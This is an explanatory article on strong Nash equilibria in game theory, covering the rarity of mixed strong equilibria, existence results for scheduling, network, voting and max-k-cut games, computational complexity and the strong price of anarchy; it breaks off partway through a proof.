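Some games have no stable pure profile. One example is a penalty kick (Taylor 2010, *How Often Should One Cooperate?*), in which the kicker and the goalkeeper each choose left or right. If they choose different sides, the kicker gets 1 and the goalkeeper gets −1. If they choose the same side, both get 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a side by tossing a fair coin. This equilibrium is also strong, because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

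Now suppose that a save on the left earns both players a bonus of 0.1. The new game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which the kicker goes left with probability 10/21 and the goalkeeper with probability 10/19. Their expected payoffs are about 0.526 and −0.476. If they instead went left with probabilities 0.5 and 0.55, their expected payoffs would rise to 0.5275 and −0.4725, so the game no longer has a strong equilibrium.

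Braggion and colleagues proved that almost any change in the payoffs would also have eliminated the strong equilibrium. Each combination of strategies that two players use in a mixed strong equilibrium can be plotted as a point, with the first player's payoff on one axis and the second player's on the other. These points must all lie on one straight line that doesn't slope upwards. In the original penalty game, the points are (0, 0) and (1, −1). The bonus adds a third point at (0.1, 0.1), which is off the line.

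The proof starts by setting aside any strategies the players do not use. Player 1 uses strategy $i$ with probability $x_i$, player 2 uses strategy $j$ with probability $y_j$, and their payoffs from that combination are $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$. Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs affects nobody's incentives, so suppose that both players expect exactly 0 in equilibrium. A player who randomises must be indifferent among the strategies in the mixture, because otherwise they would drop the worse ones. Therefore

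$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, y_j = 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i x_i\, b_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The next step uses efficiency, through the same condition on weights as in Dubey's argument. Indifference means that a player can shift probability between strategies at no cost. If each could help the other by doing so, they would exchange favours and both would gain. So at most one of them can help the other. Suppose for now that neither can. Then neither can do any harm by shifting probability, because the opposite shift would help. This gives a second set of equations:

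$$\sum_j b_{ij}\, y_j = 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i x_i\, a_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for every } j.$$

For a single strategy $i$ of player 1, the two sets of equations imply that the average of the points $(a_{ij}, b_{ij})$, weighted by the probabilities $y_j$, is (0, 0). If player 1 plays $i for certain, player 2 can reach any other weighted average of these points by changing the probabilities. If the points did not lie on one line, the possible averages would fill a polygon with (0, 0) strictly inside it. Some of them would then give both players more than 0, so the equilibrium would be inefficient. The points therefore lie on a line through (0, 0), and for the same reason the line can't slope upwards. The same argument applies to each strategy of player 2.

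We still have to show that all these lines are the same. Suppose that the points for the combinations $(i, h)$ and $(j, k)$ lay on different lines through (0, 0). The combination $(i, k)$ shares a strategy with each of them, so its point would have to lie on both lines, which meet only at (0, 0). The same is true of the point for $(j, h)$.

Because the points for each strategy average to (0, 0), they lie on both sides of (0, 0). One can therefore choose the two combinations so that the segment between their points passes through the region where both payoffs are positive. Let player 2 play $h$ and $k$ half the time each, and let player 1 mix $i$ and $j$ in the proportion that corresponds to a point in that region. Their expected payoffs are then half of that point's coordinates, because half the time both players get 0. Both players gain, which contradicts efficiency, so there is only one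 line.

In the remaining case, only one player can help the other. Suppose player 1 has a strategy that would benefit player 2. If player 2's choices made any difference to player 1, player 2 could shift slightly towards what player 1 prefers and still keep most of the benefit, so both would gain. Braggion and colleagues extend this argument to player 1's other strategies and show that player 1 must get the same payoff from every combination. The points then lie on a vertical line, or on a horizontal one if the roles are reversed.

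Apart from that degenerate case, the line slopes downwards. Two players can therefore have a mixed strong equilibrium only if their interests are directly opposed, at least over the strategies they use. In most other games, players at a mixed equilibrium could both gain by changing their strategies together.

### What "rare" means

Braggion and colleagues conclude in the 2020 journal version of the paper that games with a mixed strong equilibrium have measure zero. If the payoffs were drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting such a game would be zero. In the simplest case, two players have two strategies each, so the game has four outcomes and eight payoffs. Each outcome's pair of payoffs can be plotted as a point. If both players randomise, all four points must lie on one line, which means that six of the payoffs determine the other two. If only one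 player randomises, two of that player's payoffs must be exactly equal, which also has probability zero.

Games in a set of measure zero can still occur, and measure is a poor guide to games that have opposed interests built in. For example, the payoffs in sports and board games with one winner and one loser are not drawn independently. Every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is strong, even though zero-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero, have measure zero.

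The result extends to any number of players. Dubey had already shown that, except in special cases, everyone uses a pure strategy in a strong equilibrium of a finite game. Braggion and colleagues show that this holds even for 2-strong equilibria, which need to be stable only against deviations by single players and pairs. They again argue by counting equations. Suppose three players each randomise between two strategies. If player 3 shifts from one strategy to the other, player 3's expected payoff must stay the same. Because the equilibrium is also stable against deviations by pairs, the expected payoffs of players 1 and 2 must stay the same too, apart from degenerate cases that the proof handles separately.

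Each of player 3's two strategies must therefore give each of the three players their equilibrium payoff, which makes six equations. There are only five unknowns: one probability for player 1, one for player 2 and the three equilibrium payoffs. Each equation involves different entries from the payoff table, so in a random game the six equations generally have no solution.

With three players, however, the points need not lie on a line, and some outcomes can be bad for everyone. In an example from the same paper, each player in effect shows heads or tails. If all three match, player 1 wins 2. If player 1 is the odd one out, player 3 wins 2. If player 2 is the odd one out, player 2 wins 2. If player 3 is the odd one out, nobody wins anything.

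When all three players toss fair coins, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If player 3 keeps tossing a fair coin, player 1's expected payoff is the probability that players 1 and 2 match, and player 2's is the probability that they differ. These add up to 1, so the two players can't both get more than 0.5. The same is true of the other pairs, and the three players can't all get more than 0.5 either, as long as they randomise independently. So this is a strong equilibrium, even though everyone gets 0 a quarter of the time. Almost any change in the payoffs would destroy it.

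Pure strong equilibria can be much more robust. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B and 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing A is a strong equilibrium, because no other outcome gives either player as much. If each of the eight payoffs changes by less than 0.5, both players still get more than 1.5 from choosing A together and less than 1.5 from any other outcome, so the equilibrium is still strong. The games produced by such changes form a region of positive measure in the space of games.

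The theorem therefore shows that mixed strong equilibria are rare, but not that pure ones are. In practice, a game with no pure Nash equilibrium almost certainly has no strong equilibrium, and for other games it is almost always enough to check the pure profiles.

### How often random games have a strong equilibrium

The share of games that pass this check depends on which games one considers. The usual benchmark is a random game, in which every payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games* (Dresher, 1968) showed that the probability of at least one pure Nash equilibrium approaches $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, in large random games with any number of players. The other 37% have only mixed equilibria, so they have no strong equilibrium.

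A pure equilibrium may also be inefficient. Taylor reports formulas that J. E. Cohen published in 1998 for the probability that a pure Nash equilibrium of a random game is efficient compared with all the other pure profiles. For two players with $m$ strategies each, the probability is

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 m^2 x^{m-1} y^{m-1}\bigl(1-(1-x)(1-y)\bigr)^{(m-1)^2}\,dx\,dy.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the players' equilibrium payoffs, on a scale where each payoff in the game is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each equilibrium payoff is the largest of $m$ draws, because the player chooses a best reply. Both players change strategy in $(m-1)^2$ profiles, and each of these profiles is better for both players with probability $(1-x)(1-y)$.

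The formula gives 8/9, or about 89%, for two strategies each and 80% for three. As the number of strategies grows, the probability falls towards about 60%, because there are more alternatives that both players might prefer. A random game has exactly one pure equilibrium on average, so the probability that it has an efficient one can't be higher than these figures. At least 40% of large two-player games therefore have no strong equilibrium.

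Very small games are an exception to the rule that most games have no strong equilibrium. With two players and two strategies each, one random game in eight has no pure equilibrium. In about 5% of these games, the only pure equilibrium is worse for both players than another pure profile, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The remaining 83% have a pure equilibrium that no pure joint deviation can upset, although joint deviations in mixed strategies would upset some of these equilibria.

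Most random games with many players have no strong equilibrium, but not because all the players would gain by deviating together. Taylor reports that if everyone has the same number of strategies, the probability that a pure equilibrium is efficient approaches 1 as the number of players grows. This is unsurprising, since a better alternative would have to suit every player at once.

Pairs are much easier to satisfy. If all other players keep their current strategies, any two players face a random two-player game, in which their own current strategies are efficient with a probability of at most 8/9. 100 players can form 50 separate pairs with independent payoffs, so a pure equilibrium resists all 50 pairs with a probability of at most $(8/9)^{50}$, which is less than 0.3%. Since there is one pure equilibrium on average, the probability that the game has a strong equilibrium is also below 0.3%.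 The true probability is lower because this calculation ignores the other 4,900 pairs and every larger coalition.

Independent payoffs are a restrictive assumption, and other classes of games give different results. In symmetric two-player games, where the players have the same options and swapping their strategies swaps their payoffs, the probability of a pure Nash equilibrium approaches about 78% rather than 63%, according to *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*. In two-player zero-sum games, pure equilibria quickly become rare as the number of strategies grows. The probability of having one is 2/3 when each player has two strategies and about 4% when each has five, by a formula that Taylor gives. Yet these games always have a strong equilibrium, because their mixed equilibria are strong. Games in which all players always get the same payoff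 as each other also always have one, since no coalition can improve on the best outcome.

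## Conditions under which a strong equilibrium exists

Identical payoffs for all players can guarantee a strong equilibrium, but so can weaker conditions. If players choose from a continuous range, a strong equilibrium exists when a single profile suits every coalition. If there are finitely many profiles, one exists when the profiles can be ranked so that every profitable joint deviation leads to a lower-ranked profile. In games played on a network, existence often depends on the network's shape.

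### One profile that suits every coalition

Nessah and Tian proved that a continuous game has a strong equilibrium if it meets three conditions. The theorem appeared in a working paper, *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria* (2009), and in a journal version in 2014. Each player's strategy set must be convex and compact (here, closed and bounded). The payoffs must be continuous and concave, where concave means that a weighted average of two strategy profiles gives each player at least the same weighted average of the two payoffs. The third condition, coalition consistency, is much harder to meet.

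Suppose each coalition puts a fixed weight on each member's payoff and, taking the outsiders' strategies as given, looks for the joint strategy with the highest weighted total. These plans usually conflict, because player 1's part in the best plan for players 1 and 2 differs from player 1's part in the best plan for players 1 and 3. Coalition consistency requires weights that prevent such conflicts. Whatever profile $x$ the players start from, there must be a single profile $z$ such that, for every coalition $B$, the members' part $z_B$ maximises

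$$\sum_{i \in B} w_i^B\, u_i(\,\cdot\,, x_{-B}).$$

A fixed-point argument shows why this is enough. For each profile $x$, consider the set of profiles $z$ that meet the requirement. Concavity makes this set convex, and continuity prevents it from jumping as $x$ changes. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that assign a set to each point, then guarantees a profile that belongs to its own set. At that profile, every coalition has the highest weighted total it can reach. A joint deviation that helped every member would raise that total, so no such deviation exists.

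As an example, take two players with the payoffs

$$u_1 = 1 - x_1^2 + x_2, \qquad u_2 = 1 + x_1 - x_2^2,$$

where player 1 chooses $x_1$ between 1/3 and 2, and player 2 chooses $x_2$ between 3/4 and 2. One can think of the numbers as effort that costs the player who makes it and benefits the other. Alone, each player chooses the minimum. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the pair's total changes with $x_1$ at the rate $0.4 - 1.2x_1$, which is zero at 1/3, and with $x_2$ at the rate $0.6 - 0.8x_2$, which is zero at 3/4. So the profile (1/3, 3/4) is best for both single players and for the pair. The best choices do not depend on what anyone else does, so the same $z$ works for every $x$, and (1/3, 3/4) is a strong equilibrium.

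In this game, a strong equilibrium exists only if the product of the players' minimum efforts is at least 1/4. For any positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on their payoffs, the efforts that maximize the weighted sum without minimums are $w_2/2w_1$ and $w_1/2w_2$, whose product is always 1/4. The minimums here, 1/3 and 3/4, have a product of 1/4, which is just high enough for a strong equilibrium to exist. If both minimums were 0, each player would choose 0 and get 1, but both would get 1.25 if they each chose 1/2, so there would be no strong equilibrium.

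Coalition consistency fails for the payoffs $-x_1 + 2x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. Each player alone chooses 0. The pair's weighted total is

$$(2w_2 - w_1)\,x_1 + (2w_1 - w_2)\,x_2.$$

For (0, 0) to maximise this, $w_1$ would have to be at least twice $w_2$, and $w_2$ at least twice $w_1$, which is impossible unless both weights are zero. The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0), where both players get 0, but both would get 1 at (1, 1). The game is a prisoner's dilemma with a continuous range of choices.

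Applying the theorem requires checking every starting profile. For games with differentiable, convex costs, *Applications of Variational Analysis to Strong Nash Equilibria* (2025) gives tests that require checking only the profile in question. With two players, a Nash equilibrium is strong exactly when it minimizes a weighted sum of the players' costs for some choice of weights. With more players, a profile is a strong equilibrium if every coalition has a member whose cost is already as low as the coalition could make it. The second test is sufficient but not necessary. The profile (1/3, 3/4) fails it because each player would gain if the other made more effort.

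Other papers study existence in modified games. *Variational inequalities, Ky Fan minimax inequality, and strong nash equilibria* extends Nessah and Tian's theorem to generalised games, in which one player's choice can limit another's options. *Coalitional Nash Equilibria* (Laraki, 2014) gives existence conditions for games in which only coalitions from a given list can form.

### Ranking the outcomes

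Job scheduling requires a different argument because each job's owner must choose a single machine. Andelman and colleagues proved that every job scheduling game has a strong equilibrium when coalitions use pure strategies. This holds even for unrelated machines, where a job's size depends on the machine. For example, a program that needs a lot of memory may slow down one computer more than another.

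The proof lists each assignment's machine loads from highest to lowest and ranks the lists in lexicographic order, so the first entry where two lists differ determines which is smaller. For example, 9, 9, 6 is smaller than 10, 7, 7 because 9 is less than 10. Since there are finitely many assignments, at least one has the smallest list, and any such assignment is a strong equilibrium.

Andelman and colleagues show this by considering the smallest coalition that could gain, but there is a shorter argument. Suppose a coalition deviates from some assignment and every member gains. Let $L$ be the highest load on any machine that a member leaves. Loads change only on machines that members leave or join.

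- If a member joins a machine, its new load is that member's new cost. This is lower than the member's old cost, which was at most $L$.
- If members leave a machine and none joins it, its load falls from a level that was at most $L$.

Every machine whose load changes therefore ends up below $L$, although at least one of them started at $L$, so the sorted list becomes smaller. No such deviation is possible from an assignment that already has the smallest list.

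For example, in the earlier case of six jobs of sizes 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 on three machines, the joint deviation changes the loads from 10, 7 and 7 to 9, 9 and 6. The list becomes smaller even though the owners of the jobs of size 4 are worse off.

No coalition can improve on loads of 9, 9 and 6, so this is a strong equilibrium. But it does not have the smallest list, because the loads could all be 8, with a job of size 5 and a job of size 3 on each of two machines and the jobs of size 4 on the third. The owners of the jobs of size 3 would then have to accept a load of 8 instead of 6. Having the smallest list is therefore sufficient for a strong equilibrium but not necessary.

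The argument requires every member to gain strictly. If one member could move without gaining, the machine they joined might end up at exactly $L$, and the list might not shrink. For example, in the game with three equal jobs on two machines, the list stays at 2, 1 however often a player moves only to help another.

Harks, Klimm and Möhring give a general condition for existence in *Strong equilibria in games with the lexicographical improvement property*. A game has this property if each strategy profile can be assigned a list of numbers so that every profitable joint deviation makes the sorted list lexicographically smaller. Every finite game with the property has a strong equilibrium, and coalitions that keep making profitable deviations eventually reach one, whatever order they move in. An ordinary potential function guarantees neither result, because it accounts only for deviations by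 single players.

The property also holds in bottleneck games, in which each player picks a route through a network and tries to minimize the load on the busiest link of that route. Sending a large file is roughly like this, because the slowest link determines the speed. The argument for machines carries over to links with little change.

### Routes through a network

A strong equilibrium may not exist when drivers care about the total delay on a route, as they usually do, rather than only the delay on its worst stretch. Suppose two drivers make the same two-stage trip. In each stage, a short road takes 1 hour if one driver uses it and 3 hours if both do, while a detour always takes 4 hours. The short road is faster whatever the other driver does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both drivers take both short roads and spend 6 hours each. If one took the detour in the first stage and the other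 took it in the second, each would spend only 5 hours. Because the drivers can both gain by switching together, the only Nash equilibrium is not strong, and the game has no strong equilibrium.

This is a congestion game, in which each player picks a set of resources and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. Such games always have a pure Nash equilibrium. A driver who takes the detour loses one hour and saves the other driver two, and the two stages let the drivers take turns doing this.

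*Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games* (Epstein, Feldman and Mansour, 2007) describes a result by Holzman and Law-Yone about which networks avoid this problem. When all players have the same start and destination and congestion makes links worse, a strong equilibrium exists for all possible delays if and only if the network is extension-parallel. A single link is extension-parallel, and so is any network formed by placing two extension-parallel networks side by side between the same endpoints or by adding a single link before or after one. The two-stage trip does not qualify, because it joins two networks that each offer a choice.

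In fair cost sharing games, where the users of a link split its cost equally, a strong equilibrium exists on any network if all players have the same start and destination. Epstein and colleagues show this by having every player use the cheapest path. If that path costs $c$ and there are $n$ players, each pays $c/n$. Every other path costs at least $c$ in total, and at most $n$ players can share each of its links, so no player can pay less than $c/n$, even by deviating with a coalition.

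When players have different endpoints, the network must be more restricted to guarantee a strong equilibrium. If they all start from the same point but have different destinations, Epstein and colleagues prove that a strong equilibrium exists on every series-parallel network. These networks are built like extension-parallel ones, except that any two may also be joined end to end. If the starting points differ too, an extension-parallel network still guarantees a strong equilibrium, but a series-parallel one may not.

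The counterexample has five points in a row, V, W, X, Y and Z, and every link runs from left to right. The links between neighbours cost 1, 3, 3 and 1, in that order. Two shortcuts, from V to X and from X to Z, cost 2 each. Player 1 travels from V to Y and player 2 from W to Z.

| | Player 1's route | Player 2's route | Each pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | V–X–Y | W–X–Z | 2 + 3 = 5 |
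| **Joint deviation** | V–W–X–Y | W–X–Y–Z | 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4 |

Player 1 can reach X by the shortcut for 2, or through W for 2.5, which includes half the price of the link from W to X. The shortcut is always cheaper, and the same is true for player 2, so the game has only one Nash equilibrium. Giving up the shortcut would raise player 1's cost by 0.5 and lower player 2's by 1.5. As before, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma and could trade favours in two different parts of the network.

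A strong equilibrium can also fail to exist because coalitions compete. Epstein and colleagues study a second version of the game, in which players may divide the price of a link however they like. Suppose a link priced at 3 can serve three players, and each pair could instead buy its own link for 1.9. If all three share the first link, some pair pays at least 2 and would rather buy its own. If a pair does so, the third player has to buy another link, which brings the total to 3.8, and all three could pay less by sharing the link priced at 3. As in the partner game, every arrangement gives some coalition a reason to leave.

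Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz found a much narrower guarantee for players with a common start and destination. In their games, a link improves as more players use it, but some players can be barred from some links. Epstein and colleagues report that a strong equilibrium is then guaranteed essentially only on parallel links. In the games Epstein and colleagues study, every player may use any path to their destination. Whether a network guarantees a strong equilibrium therefore depends on who may use its links as well as on its shape.

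### Networks that the players build

Andelman and colleagues analyse a game in which players create the network by buying links to each other for a price of $\alpha$ each. Once someone has paid for a link, everyone can use it in both directions. A player's cost is the total price of the links they buy plus the sum of their distances, counted in links, to all the other players.

If $\alpha$ is at most 1, a complete network, with a link between every two players, is a strong equilibrium. A coalition that removes $x$ links saves at most $x$ in link costs, but each missing link puts at least one member further from another player. The members' distances therefore rise by at least $x$ in total, so they cannot all gain.

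If $\alpha$ is at least 2, a star is a strong equilibrium when every outer player buys a link to the centre. The centre pays nothing and is one step from everyone, so it can't gain from any deviation. The outer players are two steps from each other. A direct link between two of them costs at least 2 and saves each of them 1, so their combined saving is no more than the cost. Andelman and colleagues also rule out deviations in which outer players drop their links to the centre.

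Between these prices, there is no strong equilibrium with five or more players. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1.5 and the network is a star. Three outer players can form a triangle if each buys one link. Each pays 1.5 and is one step closer to two others, for a net gain of 0.5. But each would then rather cancel their own link, because this saves 1.5 and lengthens only one distance by 1.

Any three players with no links to one another can make the same deviation, so a stable network can't contain three such players. In larger networks, everyone must then have links to nearly everyone else, but in that case some player gains by cancelling a link. With at most four players, the game does have a strong equilibrium. Ruling out an equilibrium also requires coalitions of at least three, since no pair can gain by deviating from the star.

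### Elections

In a large election, almost any result can be a Nash equilibrium, because a single voter can rarely change who wins. Strong equilibrium is more informative because groups of voters often can change the winner. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The key concept is a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote.

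Under approval voting, if there is a Condorcet winner, some strong equilibrium elects that candidate. Call the candidate A, and suppose that all voters approve A and every candidate they prefer to A. If a coalition wants to elect B instead, all its members must prefer B to A, so they make up less than half of the voters. Even if they withdraw their approval of A, more than half of the voters still approve A. Only voters who prefer B to A approve B, so B has the approval of less than half and A still wins.

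Without a Condorcet winner, there may be no stable result. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If A wins, the second and third voters, who both prefer C to A, can elect C by approving only C. Two voters can overturn a win for B or C in the same way.

### Optimal outcomes that a group can upset

In the max-k-cut game, it seemed promising to look for a strong equilibrium among the outcomes with the highest social welfare. Each player is a transmitter that picks one of $k$ channels, and some pairs of transmitters conflict if they use the same channel. A player's payoff is the number of potential interferers on other channels. In the unweighted game, all conflicts count equally. An assignment of channels is called a colouring, and an optimal colouring has as few conflicts as possible.

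Every optimal colouring is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who gains by switching alone also reduces the number of conflicts. Gourvès and Monnot proved in 2009 that with two channels, every optimal colouring is also a strong equilibrium. Researchers conjectured that the same was true of the unweighted game with three or more channels, and by 2024 they had proved that optimal colourings resist all coalitions of up to seven players.

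*Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (Gogoi, October 2026) refutes the conjecture for every $k \ge 3$. Gogoi developed the counterexample in dialogue with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. For three channels, the game has 91 players, and the deviating coalition consists of 16 of them, in four groups of four.

| Group | Channel before | Channel after | Conflicts per member before | Conflicts per member after |
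|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 3 | 4, with group D | 3, with outsiders |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 1, with an outsider | 0 |
| **C** | 3 | 2 | 1, with an outsider | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 2 | 4, with group A | 3, with outsiders |

Every member has one conflict fewer after the deviation, yet the total number of conflicts stays at 24. Before the deviation, 16 of them are between members and 8 are between members and outsiders. Afterwards, all 24 are between members and outsiders. Ending a conflict between two members benefits both, but a new conflict with an outsider harms only one member. The coalition gains 32 from the end of its 16 internal conflicts and 8 from the end of its old conflicts with outsiders, and it loses 24 from the new ones, for a net gain of 16, or one per member. The outsiders gain 8 and lose 24, so their combined net loss of 16 equals the coalition's gain.

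The outsiders also ensure that the first colouring is optimal. They form one set of 25 for each channel, and any two outsiders from different sets interfere if they share a channel. Any colouring that doesn't give each set its own channel has at least 25 conflicts among the outsiders alone. Gogoi shows by counting cases that there are at least 24 conflicts if each set has its own channel.

If no player has more than $2k - 1$ potential interferers, a coalition cannot gain by deviating from a Nash equilibrium without reducing the total number of conflicts. In a Nash equilibrium, each player uses whichever of the $k$ channels has the fewest of their potential interferers, and so has at most one conflict. A coalition therefore has at most half as many internal conflicts as members, but to gain without reducing the total, it would have to remove at least one internal conflict per member.

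The coalition in the counterexample moves from one optimal colouring to another, and some optimal colouring of the same network may still be a strong equilibrium. Gogoi leaves open whether every unweighted max-k-cut game has an optimal colouring that is a strong equilibrium, or even has any strong equilibrium.

### How hard it is to decide whether one exists

For games outside these classes, one has to search for a strong equilibrium. Pure strong equilibria are easy to find from the full payoff table, since a computer can check each profile in turn. With many players, though, the table becomes too large to write down. Fifty players with two strategies each have more than a quadrillion profiles. Such a game has a short description if each player's payoff depends on only a few others, but the search is then much harder. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) shows that deciding whether a pure strong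 equilibrium exists in such games is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$. Problems in this class have two layers, which here are finding a profile and establishing that no coalition can deviate from it to the benefit of all its members.

With mixed strategies, the problem is NP-complete even for two players with a full payoff table, meaning a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2013), in *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium*, constructed two-player games that are especially hard for the obvious method, which tries every combination of strategies that the players might mix. Each game has a single strong equilibrium, which can involve up to half of each player's strategies, so the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of strategies.

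Gatti and colleagues stated that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete for any fixed number of players. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, showed that this conclusion does not follow for three or more players. A computer can quickly check a profile whose probabilities are given as fractions. But with three players, a game's only strong equilibria may involve irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions. Even when the probabilities are fractions, they may have exponentially many digits.

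Berthelsen and Hansen proved that with three or more players the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals. It is therefore as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Their proof translates equations into a game. Players 2 and 3 choose mixed strategies, whose probabilities represent the values of the unknowns. Player 1 picks an equation and bets on whether its left-hand side is above or below zero. Player 1 has a winning bet unless the values solve every equation. The game therefore has a Nash equilibrium in which everyone gets 0 if and only if the equations have a solution. As *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes in its entry on strong equilibrium, the hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding whether such a zero-payoff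 equilibrium exists.

For two players, small random changes to the payoffs make the problem easy. Gatti and colleagues' algorithm first checks all the pure profiles. If none is a strong equilibrium, it checks whether any of the payoff points line up as a mixed strong equilibrium would require. After a random change, the probability of such an alignment is zero, so the algorithm can report that no strong equilibrium exists. It needs the long search only when some points do line up.

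This does not help with the original game if its only strong equilibria are mixed, because the random change destroys them. By contrast, if no payoff changes by more than $\varepsilon$, an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the altered game is still nearly one in the original, since no player could gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by moving alone.

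## The strong price of anarchy, and what it shows in job scheduling

The strong price of anarchy is the social cost of a game's worst strong equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. Andelman and colleagues introduced this ratio in the 2007 conference version of their paper, to adapt the price of anarchy to players who can coordinate. In job scheduling, the gap between the two ratios can be unlimited or zero, depending on how the machines differ.

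### Four ratios and their order

Write $C(s)$ for the social cost of profile $s$ and $\mathrm{SE}$ for the set of a game's strong equilibria. The strong price of anarchy and the strong price of stability are

$$\frac{\max_{s \in \mathrm{SE}} C(s)}{\min_s C(s)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\min_{s \in \mathrm{SE}} C(s)}{\min_s C(s)}.$$

The strong price of anarchy uses the worst strong equilibrium, and the strong price of stability uses the best. Neither ratio is defined if the game has no strong equilibrium. Andelman and colleagues take the makespan as the social cost in job scheduling and the sum of the players' costs in network games. They allow only pure strategies and pure deviations in both cases.

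If a game has a strong equilibrium, then

price of stability ≤ strong price of stability ≤ strong price of anarchy ≤ price of anarchy.

All four ratios have the same denominator, so we only need to compare the numerators. Every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so the best strong equilibrium can't cost less than the best Nash equilibrium, and the worst strong equilibrium can't cost more than the worst Nash equilibrium. The middle inequality holds because the best strong equilibrium costs no more than the worst one.

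The strong price of stability can be higher than the price of stability. Epstein and colleagues show this with a variation on the cost-sharing game in which players abandon a shared route one by one. With ten players, the shared route again costs 1.01, and players one to eight have private links that cost 1, 1/2 and so on down to 1/8. Players nine and ten instead have a 0.2-cost link that only the two of them can use.

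If everyone takes the shared route, each pays 0.101. Nobody gains by leaving alone, since player eight would pay 0.125 and player nine or ten would pay 0.2. The optimum is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1. But players nine and ten can leave together and pay 0.1 each. The remaining eight would pay about 0.126 each, so player eight leaves for a link at 0.125, and the others follow. In the only strong equilibrium, nobody uses the shared route and the total cost is about 2.92, so the strong price of stability is about 2.9. Players nine and ten save 0.001 each by leaving, while player one's cost rises from 0.101 to 1.

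Coordination can therefore rule out the best equilibrium, but it never makes the worst one worse as long as a strong equilibrium exists. A network designer who wants users to accept a proposed solution needs to know whether they can talk to one another. Andelman and colleagues also cite research showing that fixed coalitions, which minimise their members' total cost, can make the outcome arbitrarily worse than if everyone acted alone.

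### A loss that only the whole group can undo

Coordination is much more useful in an example that Andelman and colleagues give for unrelated machines, where a job's load depends on the machine. The example has $m$ machines and $m$ jobs. Each job has its own machine, where it adds a load of 0.01, and it adds a load of 1 on any other machine. If every job runs on its own machine, the makespan is 0.01, which is optimal.

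If the jobs are instead shifted in a circle, so that job 2 runs on machine 1, job 3 on machine 2 and so on, with job 1 on machine $m$, every machine has a load of 1. An owner who moved a job back to its own machine would face a load of 1.01, and on any other machine the load would be 2. The shifted assignment is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and its makespan is 100 times the optimum. This ratio grows without limit as the load each job adds to its own machine approaches 0, so the price of anarchy for unrelated machines has no upper limit, even with two machines.

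Only the whole group can undo the shift. An owner can get a load below 1 only if their job is alone on their own machine, so the owner of the job now on it must join the deviation. That owner also needs their own machine to be free, and the chain continues around the circle until it includes everyone. With 50 machines, no coalition of 49 owners could make all its members better off.

If all 50 move their jobs back together, they each reduce their load from 1 to 0.01. The resulting assignment is the game's only strong equilibrium, because in any other assignment the owners of the misplaced jobs each face a load of at least 1 and would all gain by moving their jobs to the right machines together. The strong price of anarchy of this game is therefore 1, while its price of anarchy is at least 100.

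### Selfishness or lack of coordination?

Andelman and colleagues (2007) write in their abstract that the price of anarchy combines the losses from selfishness and lack of coordination, whereas the strong price of anarchy "isolates the loss originated from selfishness". In *Strong Price of Anarchy for Machine Load Balancing*, Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues (2007) are a little more cautious, writing that "one may argue" for this interpretation. The shifted jobs support it well, because coordination removes the entire loss even though the owners remain just as selfish.

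The interpretation doesn't apply to games that have no strong equilibrium. In the cost-sharing network with five points in a row, the only Nash equilibrium costs 10 and the optimum costs 8, so the price of anarchy is 1.25. But the strong price of anarchy is undefined, so it can't be used to divide this loss between the two causes. The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma, even though it is the standard example of individual interests leading to a bad outcome for everyone.

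For the same reason, a bound on the strong price of anarchy for a class of games applies only to the games in that class that have a strong equilibrium. Epstein and colleagues prove such a bound for fair cost sharing, but it doesn't apply to the five-point network, which belongs to the class but has no strong equilibrium. A low bound therefore doesn't show that players who can coordinate will do well in every game of the class, because in some games they may never settle on an outcome.

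This problem does not arise in job scheduling with pure strategies, because the assignment whose sorted list of loads is lexicographically smallest is always a strong equilibrium. The first entry in that list is the makespan, so this assignment is also optimal and the strong price of stability is always 1. But owners who can coordinate may still end up in a worse strong equilibrium.

*Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines* (Chen, Penna and Xu, 2017) collects the known bounds for $m$ machines. The table shows the highest possible ratio of an equilibrium's makespan to the optimal makespan. For machines that differ in speed, the entries show only how fast this ratio grows, up to a constant factor.

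| Machines | Nash equilibrium | Strong equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated** | No upper limit | $m$ |
| **Different speeds** | $\log m / \log\log m$ | $\log m / (\log\log m)^2$ |
| **Identical** | $2m/(m+1)$ | $2m/(m+1)$ |

### Why coordination limits the loss on unrelated machines

Andelman and colleagues first proved that, on $m$ unrelated machines, a strong equilibrium has a makespan of at most $2m - 1$ times the optimum. Let $T$ be the optimal makespan, and call a job's best machine the one where it adds the least load. The proof uses two facts.

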